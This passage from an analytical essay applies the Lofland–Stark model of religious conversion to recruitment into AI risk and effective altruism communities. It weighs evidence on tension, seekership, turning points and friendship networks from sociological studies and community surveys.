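The Nichiren Shoshu converts reported an average of just over three problems each from before they joined, and 69% recalled a "spiritual" one, such as a lack of purpose. These figures fit the model's claim about tension, but they can't show that troubled people are more likely to convert unless researchers also know how troubled people who didn't convert were.

Neither study had a control group, so Snow and Phillips turned to a 1957 University of Michigan survey of American adults. Roughly 41% had experienced marital problems, 75% had experienced problems raising their children, and 19% had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. Converts reported the same kinds of trouble. Lofland and Stark's actual claim was that converts had suffered more intensely or for longer. The survey couldn't settle that, but Lofland and Stark had offered no evidence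 for it either.

Without a control group, no one can use tension to explain why one person converted and another didn't, which is what most people want from such a theory. Tension may still be necessary for conversion, even if it is also common among people who never convert.

Max Heirich's 1977 study had a proper comparison group. He studied Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement within their church, and tested three common explanations of conversion: stress, earlier religious upbringing and direct social influence. Many of the Pentecostals reported a lot of tension. According to Greil and Rudy, so did a matched sample of people who had not joined, and the difference was not significant. Heirich concluded that stress, at least as he had measured it, could not account for the conversions. He found that upbringing didn't explain them either, but that social influence was a better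 explanation. McKinnon's *The sociology of conversion narratives* cites his study, among others, for the finding that most converts already know someone in the group and hear its message with that person.

Heirich's result is good evidence against tension as a general explanation, but it does not test the whole model. His subjects joined a movement inside a church they already belonged to, so many may have changed their outlook less than Miss Lee's followers did. Snow and Machalek list his study, along with Lofland and Stark's, among those that treat membership as if it were conversion.

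The evidence about friendship also needs a control group. The 82% figure describes how members joined, but doesn't count the friends of members who heard the same invitation and declined. If members mostly invited people they knew, most recruits would be friends or relatives even if friendship made nobody more likely to accept.

### Problems that converts discovered later

Snow and Phillips's other main criticism is a stronger challenge to the claim that tension is necessary for conversion. Some converts said they had not been aware of any serious problems until they joined. One man had thought he was "pretty cool" and learned through chanting that he had been "a total loser". Lofland and Stark defined tension as something a person feels, so a problem that someone discovers only after joining cannot have driven him to join.

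These admissions are also retrospective, but they deserve more trust than most testimony. Members told their conversion stories to attract recruits, and a miserable past makes chanting look more beneficial, so converts who admit they used to feel fine weaken their own stories.

McKinnon extends the problem from converts' memories to the way people tell stories. Any story needs something to go wrong, and a convert's story must also end in conversion. It therefore opens with troubles that conversion can solve, includes an early interest in religion to make the ending plausible, and builds to a turning point at which the answer becomes clear. The first four conditions of the model follow much the same order. McKinnon suspects that Lofland and Stark partly mistook the structure of a story for the course of a conversion. The converts need not have invented anything, since people select different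 events from their lives for different purposes, such as applying for a job or petitioning for divorce.

McKinnon's argument implies that researchers may have picked out the facts that Merwin went bankrupt and dropped out of university because they knew that he had later converted. An interviewer who hears that someone joined a religious group without any apparent earlier interest in religion will probably keep asking until they find one. The argument doesn't show that the events never happened. The bankruptcy presumably left records, and Merwin's neighbours knew that he had dropped out.

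Some conditions are easier to check than others. Greil and Rudy would trust a convert's memory that he met the group soon after moving to San Francisco more than his memory that it was a time of great tension. By that standard, claims about who introduced whom or when someone moved into a shared house are relatively safe, but claims about how unhappy someone was or whether he was really searching need evidence from before he joined.

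### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy looked for every case study with enough information to judge all seven conditions and found ten, including Lofland and Stark's original study. The other nine covered Hare Krishna and the Divine Light Mission, both from India; Nichiren Shoshu; the Mormons; the Levites, a breakaway Mormon group; two fundamentalist Christian groups; an occult church given the pseudonym "Church of the Sun"; and a group that expected contact with UFOs. Greil and Rudy classified the ten cases as follows.

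| Condition | Present | Mixed | Absent | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Religious framing or similar disposition | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seekership | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Turning point | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Affective bond with members | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak or neutralised outside ties | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Intensive interaction | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Greil and Rudy gave little weight to the results for tension, religious framing and turning points, despite the respectable totals. The evidence for tension and turning points rests on converts' memories. The result for framing is unsurprising, since people join movements whose ideas make sense to them, and a researcher who looks hard enough can find some resemblance between almost any two worldviews.

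Seekership and weak outside ties occur in the same six groups and are absent from the same four. If the two were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 210. Greil and Rudy made many of these classifications by judgement, so the precise odds mean little, but the match suggests the kind of clustering that undermines the simple funnel.

Five of the six groups with seekers were stigmatised and expected recruits to abandon much of their former lives. The sixth was the Church of the Sun, a respectable group whose members had few close friends to begin with. All four groups without seekers were respectable and let people keep their ordinary roles.

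Greil and Rudy's explanation is that members of respectable groups still have outside friends and workmates, who can come across the group without looking for it. A stigmatised group whose members have withdrawn from ordinary life mostly meets people who are already searching. Outside friends are also more likely to object to a stigmatised group, so a recruit who stays close to them is less likely to join. By this reasoning, people should need to search less before they take up AI risk now that worrying about it is more respectable.

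Greil and Rudy conclude that bonds with members and intensive interaction are crucial in every kind of group. Their evidence is good but doesn't fully support that claim. They write that intensive interaction was important in all ten cases, although their table has no evidence on it for the Mormons. The UFO group discouraged close contact among members, but Greil and Rudy count it because it demanded a very high level of commitment, which intensive interaction is supposed to produce.

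The two groups without affective bonds were the Mormons and the UFO group, and Greil and Rudy doubt that either involved conversion. The study of Mormons contained no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. The UFO group's recruits already saw themselves as "metaphysical seekers" and regarded joining as the next step in their search. Both points are reasonable, but setting exceptions aside could make the rule impossible to refute. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure how far each person's outlook had changed before checking whether that person had friends in the group.

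Greil and Rudy acknowledge another weakness in their review, which is that it compares groups while the model is about individuals. Members of one group can join for quite different reasons. In Crusade House, one of the Christian groups, only about half of the residents had changed their behaviour drastically.

### Lofland's revision and the dispute over scope

In *Becoming a World-Saver Revisited* (1978), Lofland returned to the same church with data from about a decade after his first study. By then its recruiting had become far more sophisticated, and people with no religious background were joining in noticeable numbers. This led him to think that seekership might matter less than he had assumed. Snow and Phillips report that he also came to regard the idea of a turning point as "troublesome".

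Lofland's larger complaint was that the model made converts too passive. In the model, tensions build up in them, their old plans collapse, and members befriend them. He called it "antiinteractionist", meaning that it clashed with a school of sociology, associated with Herbert Blumer, that studies how people work out the meaning of their situation with others and act on it. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* quotes his advice to study instead how people "go about converting themselves". He and Norman Skonovd later listed six types of conversion, including one that a person can accomplish largely through private study.

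Snow and Phillips responded to the charge of passivity by accepting that most converts had been interested from the start and that nobody had forced them to join. But an interest in something doesn't explain how it comes to dominate a person's life, and people can't convert themselves to an outlook they have never encountered. Snow and Phillips think intensive interaction both introduces people to the outlook and makes it central to their lives. This is convincing for chanting, which newcomers learned from members, but less so for an outlook that a person can learn thoroughly from books.

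Scholars also disagree about how widely Lofland meant the model to apply. In 1965, he and Stark wrote that it offered "some rudiments of a general account" of conversion to deviant views, but that few of its features might generalise. A year later, according to Snow and Phillips, Lofland called its application "universal" in his book on the group. By 1978 he was complaining that too many researchers applied it to the groups they studied instead of developing their own models. According to Breschel in *Lofland, John*, he maintained at that time that he had only meant to show how one might build a model for a particular movement.

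Greil and Rudy accept this, and write that Lofland and Stark never claimed to have a general model. The 1965 article doesn't support them. Though cautious, it plainly offered the model as a starting point for studying other groups, so the researchers who tested it elsewhere were using it as intended. It is fairer to judge Lofland by the 1965 version than by the bolder claim of 1966 or the narrower one of 1978.

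### Which conditions survive

Lofland and Stark relied less on retrospective testimony than some of their critics did. Lofland observed several people while they were deciding whether to join, and he could compare what they said with what their neighbours and workmates remembered. He also saw recruitment fail with a soldier and a newly married student, who came close to joining but each lacked a condition that the converts met.

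The model also fits best in groups like the one it was based on. Greil and Rudy found all seven conditions in Hare Krishna and the Divine Light Mission, both stigmatised and demanding groups. However, the Hare Krishna result is weaker than it looks, because Snow and Phillips cite the study behind it as an example of using the model uncritically to sort data already collected.

Better support comes from Mark Galanter, who measured people during a Unification Church workshop instead of asking members to look back. Greil and Rudy report that attendees scored lower on a well-being scale than a matched group of non-members. Tension may therefore have helped bring people to the workshop, unless the workshop itself lowered their well-being. Attendees who went on to join had fewer outside affiliations than those who did not, as the Lofland–Stark model predicts. Eileen Barker's larger study of the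 same church also found differences between people who joined and people who didn't.

Tension, religious framing and turning points are therefore not necessary for conversion in general, though each may make it more likely. Seekership and weak outside ties matter mainly where a group is stigmatised or asks people to leave their old lives. Bonds with members and intensive interaction are the best-supported conditions, because the evidence for them comes from several kinds of group and depends less on how people remember their feelings.

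The effect of intensive interaction is harder to establish, because people may move into a shared house because they are already becoming committed. One of Lofland and Stark's cases suggests that contact has some effect of its own. The German immigrant's older sister was lukewarm, and members spent about 11 months pressing her to give up her apartment. Within two months of moving in she was totally dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

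Another reason for caution is that most of these researchers counted members instead of measuring beliefs. People who like a group's members and spend time with them tend to join, whatever they think of its doctrine. Greil and Rudy cite evidence that people could commit themselves to Hare Krishna long before they understood or accepted its ideas, and that active members of the UFO group had persistent doubts. By contrast, the newly married student in Lofland and Stark's study gave up the group for his wife while he still thought its message was probably true, and stopped believing it only after months away from his friends there.

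## Tension, searching and turning points before first contact

The first four conditions of the Lofland–Stark model are awkward to apply to the AI risk communities because most people in them are not religious. Lofland and Stark described converts who felt acute and lasting tension, saw their problems in religious terms, searched among churches and met the missionaries at a turning point. A secular recruit might instead feel a gap between her ambitions and her circumstances, and approach problems through calculation and argument. She might move between intellectual scenes such as online atheism and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. Her turning point might be starting or finishing university.

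In practice, first contact can be less dramatic. In mathbabe's *An interview with someone who left Effective Altruism* (2024), the interviewee, E, describes loving a first philosophy class at 16 or 17. The class read Peter Singer's article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", which argues that people who can prevent great suffering with little sacrifice ought to do so, however far away the sufferers are. This introduced E to the ideas behind effective altruism. E evidently had a taste for argument, but a teacher presumably chose the reading, so E need not have been searching for anything, and a high school class is hardly a turning point.

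### A secular way of framing problems

Lofland and Stark's second condition has to be rewritten here, because they thought that secular explanations kept people out of the group they studied. Taken literally, it would exclude most of the people discussed here. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of effective altruists, which collected 2,513 valid responses, 86% of respondents said they were agnostic, atheist or non-religious.

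That is far above the 28% of Americans who were religiously unaffiliated in 2025, according to PRRI's *Who Are Religiously Unaffiliated Americans?* But most of the effective altruists were between 25 and 34, and younger Americans are less religious. Catholic News Agency reports that 42% of millennials did not identify with a religion in 2024. On these figures, age accounts for about a quarter of the gap between effective altruists and the public. The comparison is rough, since many effective altruists are not American and the figures don't adjust for education.

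More generally, the condition would be that recruits already think about problems in the way the group's message assumes. For AI risk, this means asking how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, and being willing to accept a strange conclusion if the argument for it seems sound. Rival ways of framing problems may also be secular. Someone who sees AI mainly as a matter of corporate power already knows whom to blame and will probably join a different campaign. Someone who regards dread about the future as a symptom of anxiety may see a therapist.

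The broader condition is easier to satisfy, so the evidence for it has to concern the time before recruits met the group. Some comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran in late 2020. Most of the 217 respondents were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of AI safety. A number of them had read older work by Singer that doesn't mention effective altruism, and later discovered the movement independently. Four had found the 80,000 Hours website by searching the web for something related to high-impact careers. These people were asking the movement's questions before they knew it existed.

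Singer's course at Princeton introduced two respondents to effective altruism, and nearly all the other classes respondents named were also in philosophy. Their classmates would make a good comparison group, because everyone who takes such a course practises this kind of reasoning and most never join. A taste for argument may therefore be close to necessary for taking up AI risk, but it can't explain why one student in a seminar did so and another didn't.

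### Religious upbringing

Few members seem to have been raised with their secular outlook. Nearly nine in ten LessWrong survey respondents are atheists or agnostics, but fewer than three in ten describe their childhood families that way. A similar share grew up in committed religious families.

Many other Americans have also left religion. The Survey Center on American Life's *The Decline of Religion in American Family Life* (2019) found that 12% of Americans had grown up outside a formal religious tradition and 28% were unaffiliated when surveyed. That net shift of about 16 percentage points compares with about 60 among LessWrong readers. The surveys asked different questions, which matters because a family can be Protestant by affiliation and agnostic in practice. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, which compares readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten with the American public,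 has a similar problem because the blog's data on religion at 16 are less precise. Still, better measurement would probably not remove a difference this large.

A person who has already given up one worldview may find it easier to take up another. Leaving a religion might therefore make someone more open to arguments about AI risk, but only if they left before encountering those arguments. Yudkowsky's Sequences argue against religion, so some readers may instead have become atheists because of LessWrong.

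### Tension and mental health

Lofland and Stark's converts included a plywood worker who had failed at two colleges. The AI risk communities attract many people with better prospects. In Rethink Charity's survey, 20% of respondents had studied for their first degree at one of the world's top 20 universities. Such people can still feel acute tension, because Lofland and Stark's model defines it by how people see their lives. A good offer from a consulting firm may dismay a student who hopes to change the course of history. But many ambitious students at selective universities fear an ordinary career, and few of them devote themselves to AI risk.

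Mental health is the closest thing to tension that anyone has measured in these communities. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* compared readers with base rates from Wikipedia, mostly for the United States, and concluded that readers were at significant extra risk of autism, ADHD and depression. This is weak evidence for the tension condition. Autism and ADHD begin in childhood, and a person can have either and be content. Depression is closer to what Lofland and Stark meant, but it is also more common among young adults, and LessWrong's readers are young. A survey of existing readers also can't show who was depressed before finding the site, and some may have become depressed from reading about human extinction.

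The evidence on effective altruists is even less useful for this purpose. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* analysed 352 responses and found that depression and anxiety were the most common problems. The organisers wanted to learn about the experiences of members who struggle, not to measure how many do, so their figures cannot be compared with those for the right comparison group, students at the same universities.

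Astral Codex Ten's 2025 survey could support a better test. Scott Alexander released the answers of about 5,500 readers, with ages grouped by decade, and says the survey covers ADHD, among other things. A researcher could compare readers in their twenties with other people that age, though the problem of timing would remain.

*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* finds that Astral Codex Ten readers are about as likely as other Americans to be single or married. This is crude evidence against the idea that recruits are unusually lonely. The result surprised the author, who relied heavily on AI-written code and warned readers to be suspicious of the analysis. The blog's readers are also younger than the public, so the match may be a coincidence.

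Members look back with some regret on the time before they joined. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports that Open Philanthropy's respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age for them to do so. This is probably a mild case of biographical reconstruction, in which people judge their late teens by a standard they adopted later, though they may have spent those four years feeling that something was missing.

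The message can also produce the tension that, under the model, should come before it. In his article, Singer tells comfortable readers that they are failing in a serious duty, and people who warn about AI tell them that they may not grow old. Some of the Buddhists Snow and Phillips studied likewise discovered their problems only after joining. Until someone measures how people felt before they heard about AI risk, there is no good reason to think that those who took it up were more troubled than those who didn't.

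### Searching

A secular seeker would be someone who had tried one intellectual scene, found its answers inadequate and looked for better ones elsewhere. She might have spent her teens arguing about God on the internet, concluded that atheism didn't help her decide what to do with her life, and turned to transhumanism because it offered a plan. Yudkowsky's story has some of this restlessness, but he adopted his plan to build a superintelligence as soon as he came across the idea.

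In Open Philanthropy's survey, 13 of the 217 respondents (6%) described finding two related scenes independently, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learning only later that they were connected. The true share is probably much higher, because respondents weren't asked about it. These people read widely, but they may have done so out of curiosity rather than dissatisfaction. The four respondents who searched the web for high-impact careers come closer to Lofland and Stark's seekers, since they had a problem and wanted a solution. A teenager who starts *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* because she likes Harry Potter may find a worldview without having searched for one.

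Respondents who first encountered a neighbouring set of ideas usually named rationality or Bostrom's work on extinction. They only occasionally named transhumanism or futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. There is some evidence of a path from atheism to effective altruism. Sam Harris, who became famous as a critic of religion, interviewed William MacAskill on his podcast in 2020 and publicly signed a pledge to give away part of his income. About 7% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, and around 60% of those named Harris's, which is roughly 4% of the whole sample. However, these listeners may have followed a familiar broadcaster to a new subject without being seekers.

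Opinion research makes a longer path, from atheism through transhumanism to AI risk, at least plausible. Religion Watch's *Current Research* (2026) describes a survey in which John H. Evans found that atheists and agnostics supported radical human enhancement most, while church-attending conservative Protestants opposed it most strongly. But Evans measured people's opinions, not whether they had moved between communities, and many atheists presumably support enhancement without ever taking part in a transhumanist community.

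To show that searching matters, a study would have to follow people who read the same blogs and listen to the same podcasts, and test whether the dissatisfied ones are more likely to take up AI risk. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first encountered these ideas by about 2015, when the argument about AI was harder to find, so the survey provides little evidence about whether recent recruits were searching.

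### University as a turning point

The age figures at first seem to support the fourth condition well. Rose's average of 20 is the median age at which respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas; the mean was a little over 21. 27% first heard of them at 18 or younger, and 9% at 16 or younger. Moss (2021), in *EA Survey 2020*, found that people who got involved at about 20 were more engaged than those who started younger or older. Students have left home, have few obligations and must soon choose a career, so it would make sense if they were unusually open to a new plan for their lives.

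Recruiters sought out students, so an age pattern among members can't show that students are at a turning point unless researchers also know how many people of each age heard the message and ignored it. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey gave university groups 65% to 75% of the credit they gave to all effective altruist groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that a movement reaches 9,000 students and 1,000 people in their thirties, and that 2% of each group join. It gains 180 students and 20 older people, so students make up 90% of recruits despite being no more receptive. If the older people were twice as receptive, 40 would join, and students would still make up 82% of recruits.

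Differences between universities also suggest that recruiting matters. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received the vast majority of the credit that respondents gave to groups at the 15 top-ranked universities, while those at Princeton and MIT received much less. Rose notes that some groups were newer than others, which would help explain the difference. Turning points such as leaving home, graduating and worrying about a career may still be necessary for conversion, but students at Princeton and MIT go through them too, so they can't explain why one selective university produced so many more recruits than another.

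The ages do not fit the condition very closely either. Most students start a degree at 18 or 19 and finish at 21 or 22, so someone who first hears about AI risk at 20 is usually midway through a degree, when nothing has ended. Finishing university could still matter later. Respondents typically came to the attention of Open Philanthropy's advisers two to four years after first contact, which would be around graduation for someone who began at 20. But it might also take about that long to learn a subject, meet the people in it and do something they notice.

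The choice of sample probably strengthened this pattern. Open Philanthropy invited people whom its staff and advisers already knew and expected to have valuable careers, and it favoured those who had come to their attention since 2017. A 45-year-old accountant who read Bostrom and began donating probably would not have been invited. Rose acknowledges that the survey mostly captured success stories and included few people who started towards this work and then gave up.

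Moss's finding is harder to explain away because it compares people who had all joined, and reaching more students would increase their number without making each of them more engaged. Moss found the peak at about 20 among both recent recruits and people who had joined years earlier. But he warns that less engaged members may have dropped out before they could answer, and that people who joined at 20 may have stayed or left at different rates from the rest. The movement also offers students more to do. Of all respondents, 44% said they had changed their career plans because of effective altruism, which is much easier for a 20-year-old than for someone with a profession and a mortgage.

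That last explanation keeps part of Lofland and Stark's idea. Their bankrupt landlord could start again because he had nothing left to protect, and a student may be free to start because she has not yet built anything she would have to give up. If so, a recent crisis or change matters only as one way of having little to lose. A recruiter could test this by inviting equal numbers of first-year, middle-year and final-year students to the same course and seeing who was still involved two years later. If turning points matter more, first-year and final-year students should be more likely to stay than middle-year students. If freedom from obligations matters more, all three groups should stay at similar rates.

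People also join well after university. Recent recruits to effective altruism got involved at about 28 on average, compared with about 25 for the earliest members. Some had probably just lost a job or ended a relationship, but the same is true of many people that age who never join anything. A researcher who counts any such event as a turning point will therefore find one in almost everyone's life, whether or not they joined.

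## Friends and personal networks

When Miss Lee began looking for American converts, she spoke at several public events, but nobody who heard her joined. The sociologist Sean Everton recounts in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* (2013) that her first three converts were women who became her close friends after she took a room with one of them. Friendship had also drawn Miss Lee to the faith. She lived in Mr. Chang's house in Korea because she enjoyed his company, though she recalled that at the time she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Lofland and Stark drew on cases like hers when they described final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

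People can come to share a friend's opinion for different reasons. Some conform because they are afraid of losing the friend. Others seriously consider a strange argument because someone they like is making it, or treat the friend's belief as evidence because they trust the friend's judgment. Lofland and Stark don't separate these reasons. Someone persuaded by the argument should keep the belief after leaving the friends behind, but someone who was merely conforming should lose it, as the newly married student did within months.

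Stark's *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History* later turned the remark into a rule that people convert when their attachments to members outweigh their attachments to everyone else. The rule is hard to test because nobody has a scale for attachments, and a researcher who knows that someone converted will be tempted to assume that their attachments to members were stronger.

### The Mormon missionary records

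Stark and William Bainbridge published better evidence in 1980. A Mormon sociologist, Armand Mauss, had given Stark data on how missionaries' contacts with outsiders turned out. The records covered every missionary in Washington State in 1976 and 1977, and they included the failures, which converts' testimonies leave out. Everton gives these success rates:

| How the missionaries met the person | Contacts that led to conversion |
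|---|---|
| Knocking on doors | 0.1% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, and the missionaries did not say who | 7% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, and the missionaries said who | 8% |
| In the home of a Mormon friend or relative | about 50% |

For missionaries, a meeting in a friend's home was about 500 times as likely to succeed as a knock on a stranger's door. Friendship can't account for all of that difference. Someone who agrees to spend an evening with missionaries is already more interested than someone who merely answers the door. Members also chose whom to invite, and presumably left out friends they expected to be dismissive.

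To the person answering the door, the visits in the second row, where missionaries didn't mention the friend, would have looked much like any other cold call, yet they succeeded 70 times as often. Mentioning the friend raised the rate only from 7% to 8%. Most of the gain over ordinary doorstep visits must therefore have come from members' skill in picking people likely to convert, or from goodwill towards Mormons that the friendship had already created. The church encouraged members to build this goodwill, and an article in its official magazine told them to form close friendships with outsiders first and leave religion until later.

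After decades of stressing social ties, Stark acknowledged that doctrine matters too. People who change religion tend to choose one close to the one they grew up in, and Mormonism has usually grown faster in Christian societies than elsewhere. Friends evidently have more influence on people who already share many of their beliefs.

Personal ties also affected who stayed. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the world to end soon and had formed mainly among relatives. Of the leaders' close kin, 14% quit, compared with 25% of members related only to the leaders' kin, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. In *Networks and Religion*, Everton compares this with a study of voluntary organisations in general, which lose members at the edge faster than those at the centre, partly because people at the edge have more ties outside the organisation.

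### Other movements

Also in 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson used other researchers' studies to compare how movements had recruited their members. The movements ranged from the March of Dimes, a health charity, to Catholic Pentecostals. All but one had recruited more than half of their members through friends and relatives, and several more than 90%. Snow and Phillips's figure of 82% for Nichiren Shoshu is typical.

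Hare Krishna was the exception. It made members cut their ties with outsiders, so they had no outside friends to invite and had to approach strangers in public places. Everton thinks this kept the movement small, which is plausible, but the case also shows that strangers can be converted.

These comparisons, like Snow and Phillips's, leave out the friends who were asked and declined. Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, covered both students who took part and students who did not. The main difference he found was whether a student knew someone who was going or who was already involved in the civil rights movement. Many students sympathized with the campaign's aims, but taking part was dangerous, so knowing another volunteer may have decided which of them acted on their beliefs. This is closer to the step from verbal to total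 convert than to a change of worldview.

### Joining before believing

Ziad Munson's *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* suggests that people can get involved in a movement before they share its beliefs. Munson, a sociologist at Lehigh University, collected the life histories of 82 anti-abortion activists in four American cities. Only 13% had made the first approach to an organisation, according to the political scientist Jon Shields, who reviewed the book. Roughly half had been ambivalent about abortion or in favour of abortion rights. When the activists attended their first event, 23% were pro-choice and 20% undecided, according to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness*.

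Munson also interviewed people who held similar views but had never become active. According to Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, his central question was why only some people who fervently oppose abortion join the movement. He concludes that people often go to an event with a friend or acquaintance and develop firm beliefs as they take part.

These accounts rely on memory, and saying she used to be pro-choice helps an activist's cause, so a few may have exaggerated how much their views changed. But it is hard to believe that more than four in ten activists are wrong about their own former opinions on one of the most familiar questions in American politics.

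If AI risk communities work the same way, some people will join a reading group because a friend is going, and start to worry about extinction months later. In Lofland and Stark's account, by contrast, people profess the belief first and give it their time later. Researchers who ask only active members what they believe could not tell which came first.

Friends can also get people to take part without changing their beliefs. Everton describes a study by Ellison and Sherkat of a national survey of Black Americans from 1979 and 1980. In the South, people who saw their friends more often also went to church more often, but elsewhere there was no significant difference. Ellison and Sherkat's explanation is that churches were so central to Black social life in the South, especially in rural areas, that people who stayed away could lose standing in the community. AI safety may be similarly central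 to social life in some shared houses in Berkeley, but in most places people can skip a meetup without losing standing.

### How effective altruists got involved

Among the AI risk communities, effective altruism has the most data on how people join. In the movement's 2024 survey, people most often first heard about it through a personal contact, but only 17.9% of respondents gave that answer. Another 15.8% named 80,000 Hours, and 12.7% a book, article or blog post. Of the 201 people who said more about the contact, 35% mentioned a friend and 17% a family member.

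The 17.9% figure is very low compared with those for the religious groups. Adding everyone who first heard through a local or university group brings the total to only about a quarter. Most effective altruists came across the idea in something they read, watched or listened to.

Friends mattered more later on. When another question asked respondents to select everything that had been important for getting involved, 59.2% chose 80,000 Hours and 45% chose personal contact, the two most common answers. Only about 30% had chosen personal contact in the years up to 2020. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* found that 44% did, so the share had risen by then and has since levelled off.

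In 2014, LessWrong had introduced 39.1% of respondents to effective altruism, more than any other source, but by 2024 its share was in single figures. Another website, 80,000 Hours, largely replaced it, making the biggest gain of any source after having introduced no more than 5% of respondents in 2014 and 2015. Personal contact grew less, from about 15% of introductions in the early surveys to 22.6% in 2022, and then fell back. LessWrong may still be persuading people about AI, because readers who take up AI risk there and never think of themselves as effective altruists have no reason to fill in the survey.

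Highly engaged respondents were much more likely than less engaged ones to say personal contact had been important (60.9% compared with 26.5%). There was a similar gap for groups (40.5% and 19%), but only a small one for 80,000 Hours (62.1% and 55.8%). Taken at face value, these figures fit the Lofland–Stark model well, since nearly everyone has read the website, but the people who went further were more likely to have known somebody.

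### Influences on people working on AI risk

Open Philanthropy's two surveys are smaller but closer to the subject, because most respondents were working on catastrophic risks or considering it. In 2020 the funder asked people to list everything that had made their careers more useful than those of siblings or classmates who had started out much like them, and then to pick the four most important items. The comparison was meant to make respondents consider what would otherwise have happened to them. They gave 867 answers, including a supportive family and a naturally open mind. A little under half were clearly connected with effective altruism or related communities.

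Among answers that named something specific, Rose gave about 40% of the credit to organisations, 30% to particular people the respondent had dealt with directly, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to groups and discussion forums. A few individuals who gave advice or made introductions received as much credit as entire organisations. But specific answers made up only 38% of the total, so named people received roughly 11% of all credit.

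The 2023 survey again asked respondents to name four influences, without offering a list. Asya Bergal published the results in 2026. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group, 66 (20%) named 80,000 Hours, 38 (12%) named effective altruism conferences and 37 (11%) named Yudkowsky's writing. MacAskill's writing came next among authors, with 17.

Friends are missing from Bergal's table of common answers, but we can't infer much from that about how much they mattered. Bergal gives "my partner" as an example of what people wrote. The table counts university groups as one answer, so 82 people naming them can put them at the top, but if 82 people each named a different friend, each friend would be counted once and none would appear.

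University groups also work largely through friendship. Gabe, who responded to Bergal's separate request for career stories, arrived at Harvard before it had a formal AI safety team. Someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and he joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. He later ran the team that developed there and then worked at OpenAI. A person like Gabe could credit the group, the book or the other students, and the choice would be close to arbitrary.

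In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of the credit that respondents gave to all groups. In her first month, a student at one of those universities could meet several people who took AI risk seriously, while at most other universities she would have had to find them online.

### Adam and Catherine

Two of Bergal's stories show how friendship and argument can work together. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the summaries, and Bergal lightly edited them. The stories are examples of what can happen, but they can't show how typical it is.

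Adam made most of his close friends in the Harvard reading group before he became convinced that the problem was urgent. He thought the group's members were extremely cool. At one of its retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He then joined a training programme there, took time off from his degree and stayed on.

He was convinced by the improvement in language models, which every student at Harvard could see, but most did not conclude that they should leave university to work on safety. His friends probably affected how he interpreted it. People who discuss extinction every week treat a new model as a reason to revise their forecasts, whereas other students may have thought mainly about what it meant for their essays. Lofland and Stark observed something similar in the shared houses of the converts they studied, where members interpreted the day's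 events together.

Catherine was more of a seeker. Before university, she found 80,000 Hours by searching online for careers advice, and read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. She later helped run events for Oxford's effective altruism group, and her arguments with friends there drew her into AI safety. Someone from the group told her to apply for a summer fellowship. She then did a second fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, and applied to Open Philanthropy as she was graduating.

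Her friends kept up an argument long enough to interest her in a subject she hadn't chosen, which a website can't easily do because readers can click away. One of them also told her about an opening and said she should go for it. People in every profession encourage each other this way, and it doesn't require a change of belief.

Catherine resembles Lester, who became close to Miss Lee while she was still answering his objections. In both cases the friendship came before agreement and gave the arguments time to persuade them. The arguments also mattered. If Catherine's friends had been unable to answer her objections, she might have stayed friends with them and worked on global health, as many effective altruists do.

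By contrast, Aric, whom Bergal also asked, knew the leaders of Stanford's effective altruism group but never found time to take part. These friendships had no visible effect until the same people invited him to help with a project at MIT. A later workshop persuaded him that AI safety was important. If a survey had asked whether he knew any members, he would have answered yes even during the period when he wasn't involved.

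### What 45% can and cannot show

None of these surveys included people who heard the same arguments and did not join, so the finding that 45% of members cite a personal contact does not show whether contact has a large effect on joining, no effect or even a negative one.

Suppose that, of 100,000 people similar in age, education and interests, 1,000 have joined the movement, and that 450 of those 1,000 had a personal contact in it. Estimating the effect of contact requires knowing how many of the other 99,000 also had one.

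| Non-members who also had a contact | Joined, among people with a contact | Joined, among people without |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

In all three rows, the survey would show that 45% of members had a contact. In the first row, 450 members and 4,950 non-members had a contact, so 8.3% of people with a contact joined. Only 550 of the 94,600 people without a contact joined, so those with one were about fourteen times as likely to join. In the second row, contact makes no difference. In the third, people who knew a member were only about half as likely to join as people who didn't, perhaps because the members they knew put them off.

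The LDS (Mormon) Church's *What Are Nonmembers Interested In?* (1977) reports that 79% of converts had a Mormon friend, neighbour or colleague they respected before they began to investigate the faith, and that 42% had Mormon relatives. These figures alone don't show that such ties led to conversion, since in a mostly Mormon town almost everyone who never joined could report them too.

CEA counted about 10,000 people who engaged repeatedly with effective altruism in 2025. If each of them knew 200 outsiders, and no two knew the same person, two million people would know a member. That rough upper limit is less than 1% of the US population, even if all two million lived there. Members were therefore far more likely to have known a member before joining than people in the general public are to know one.

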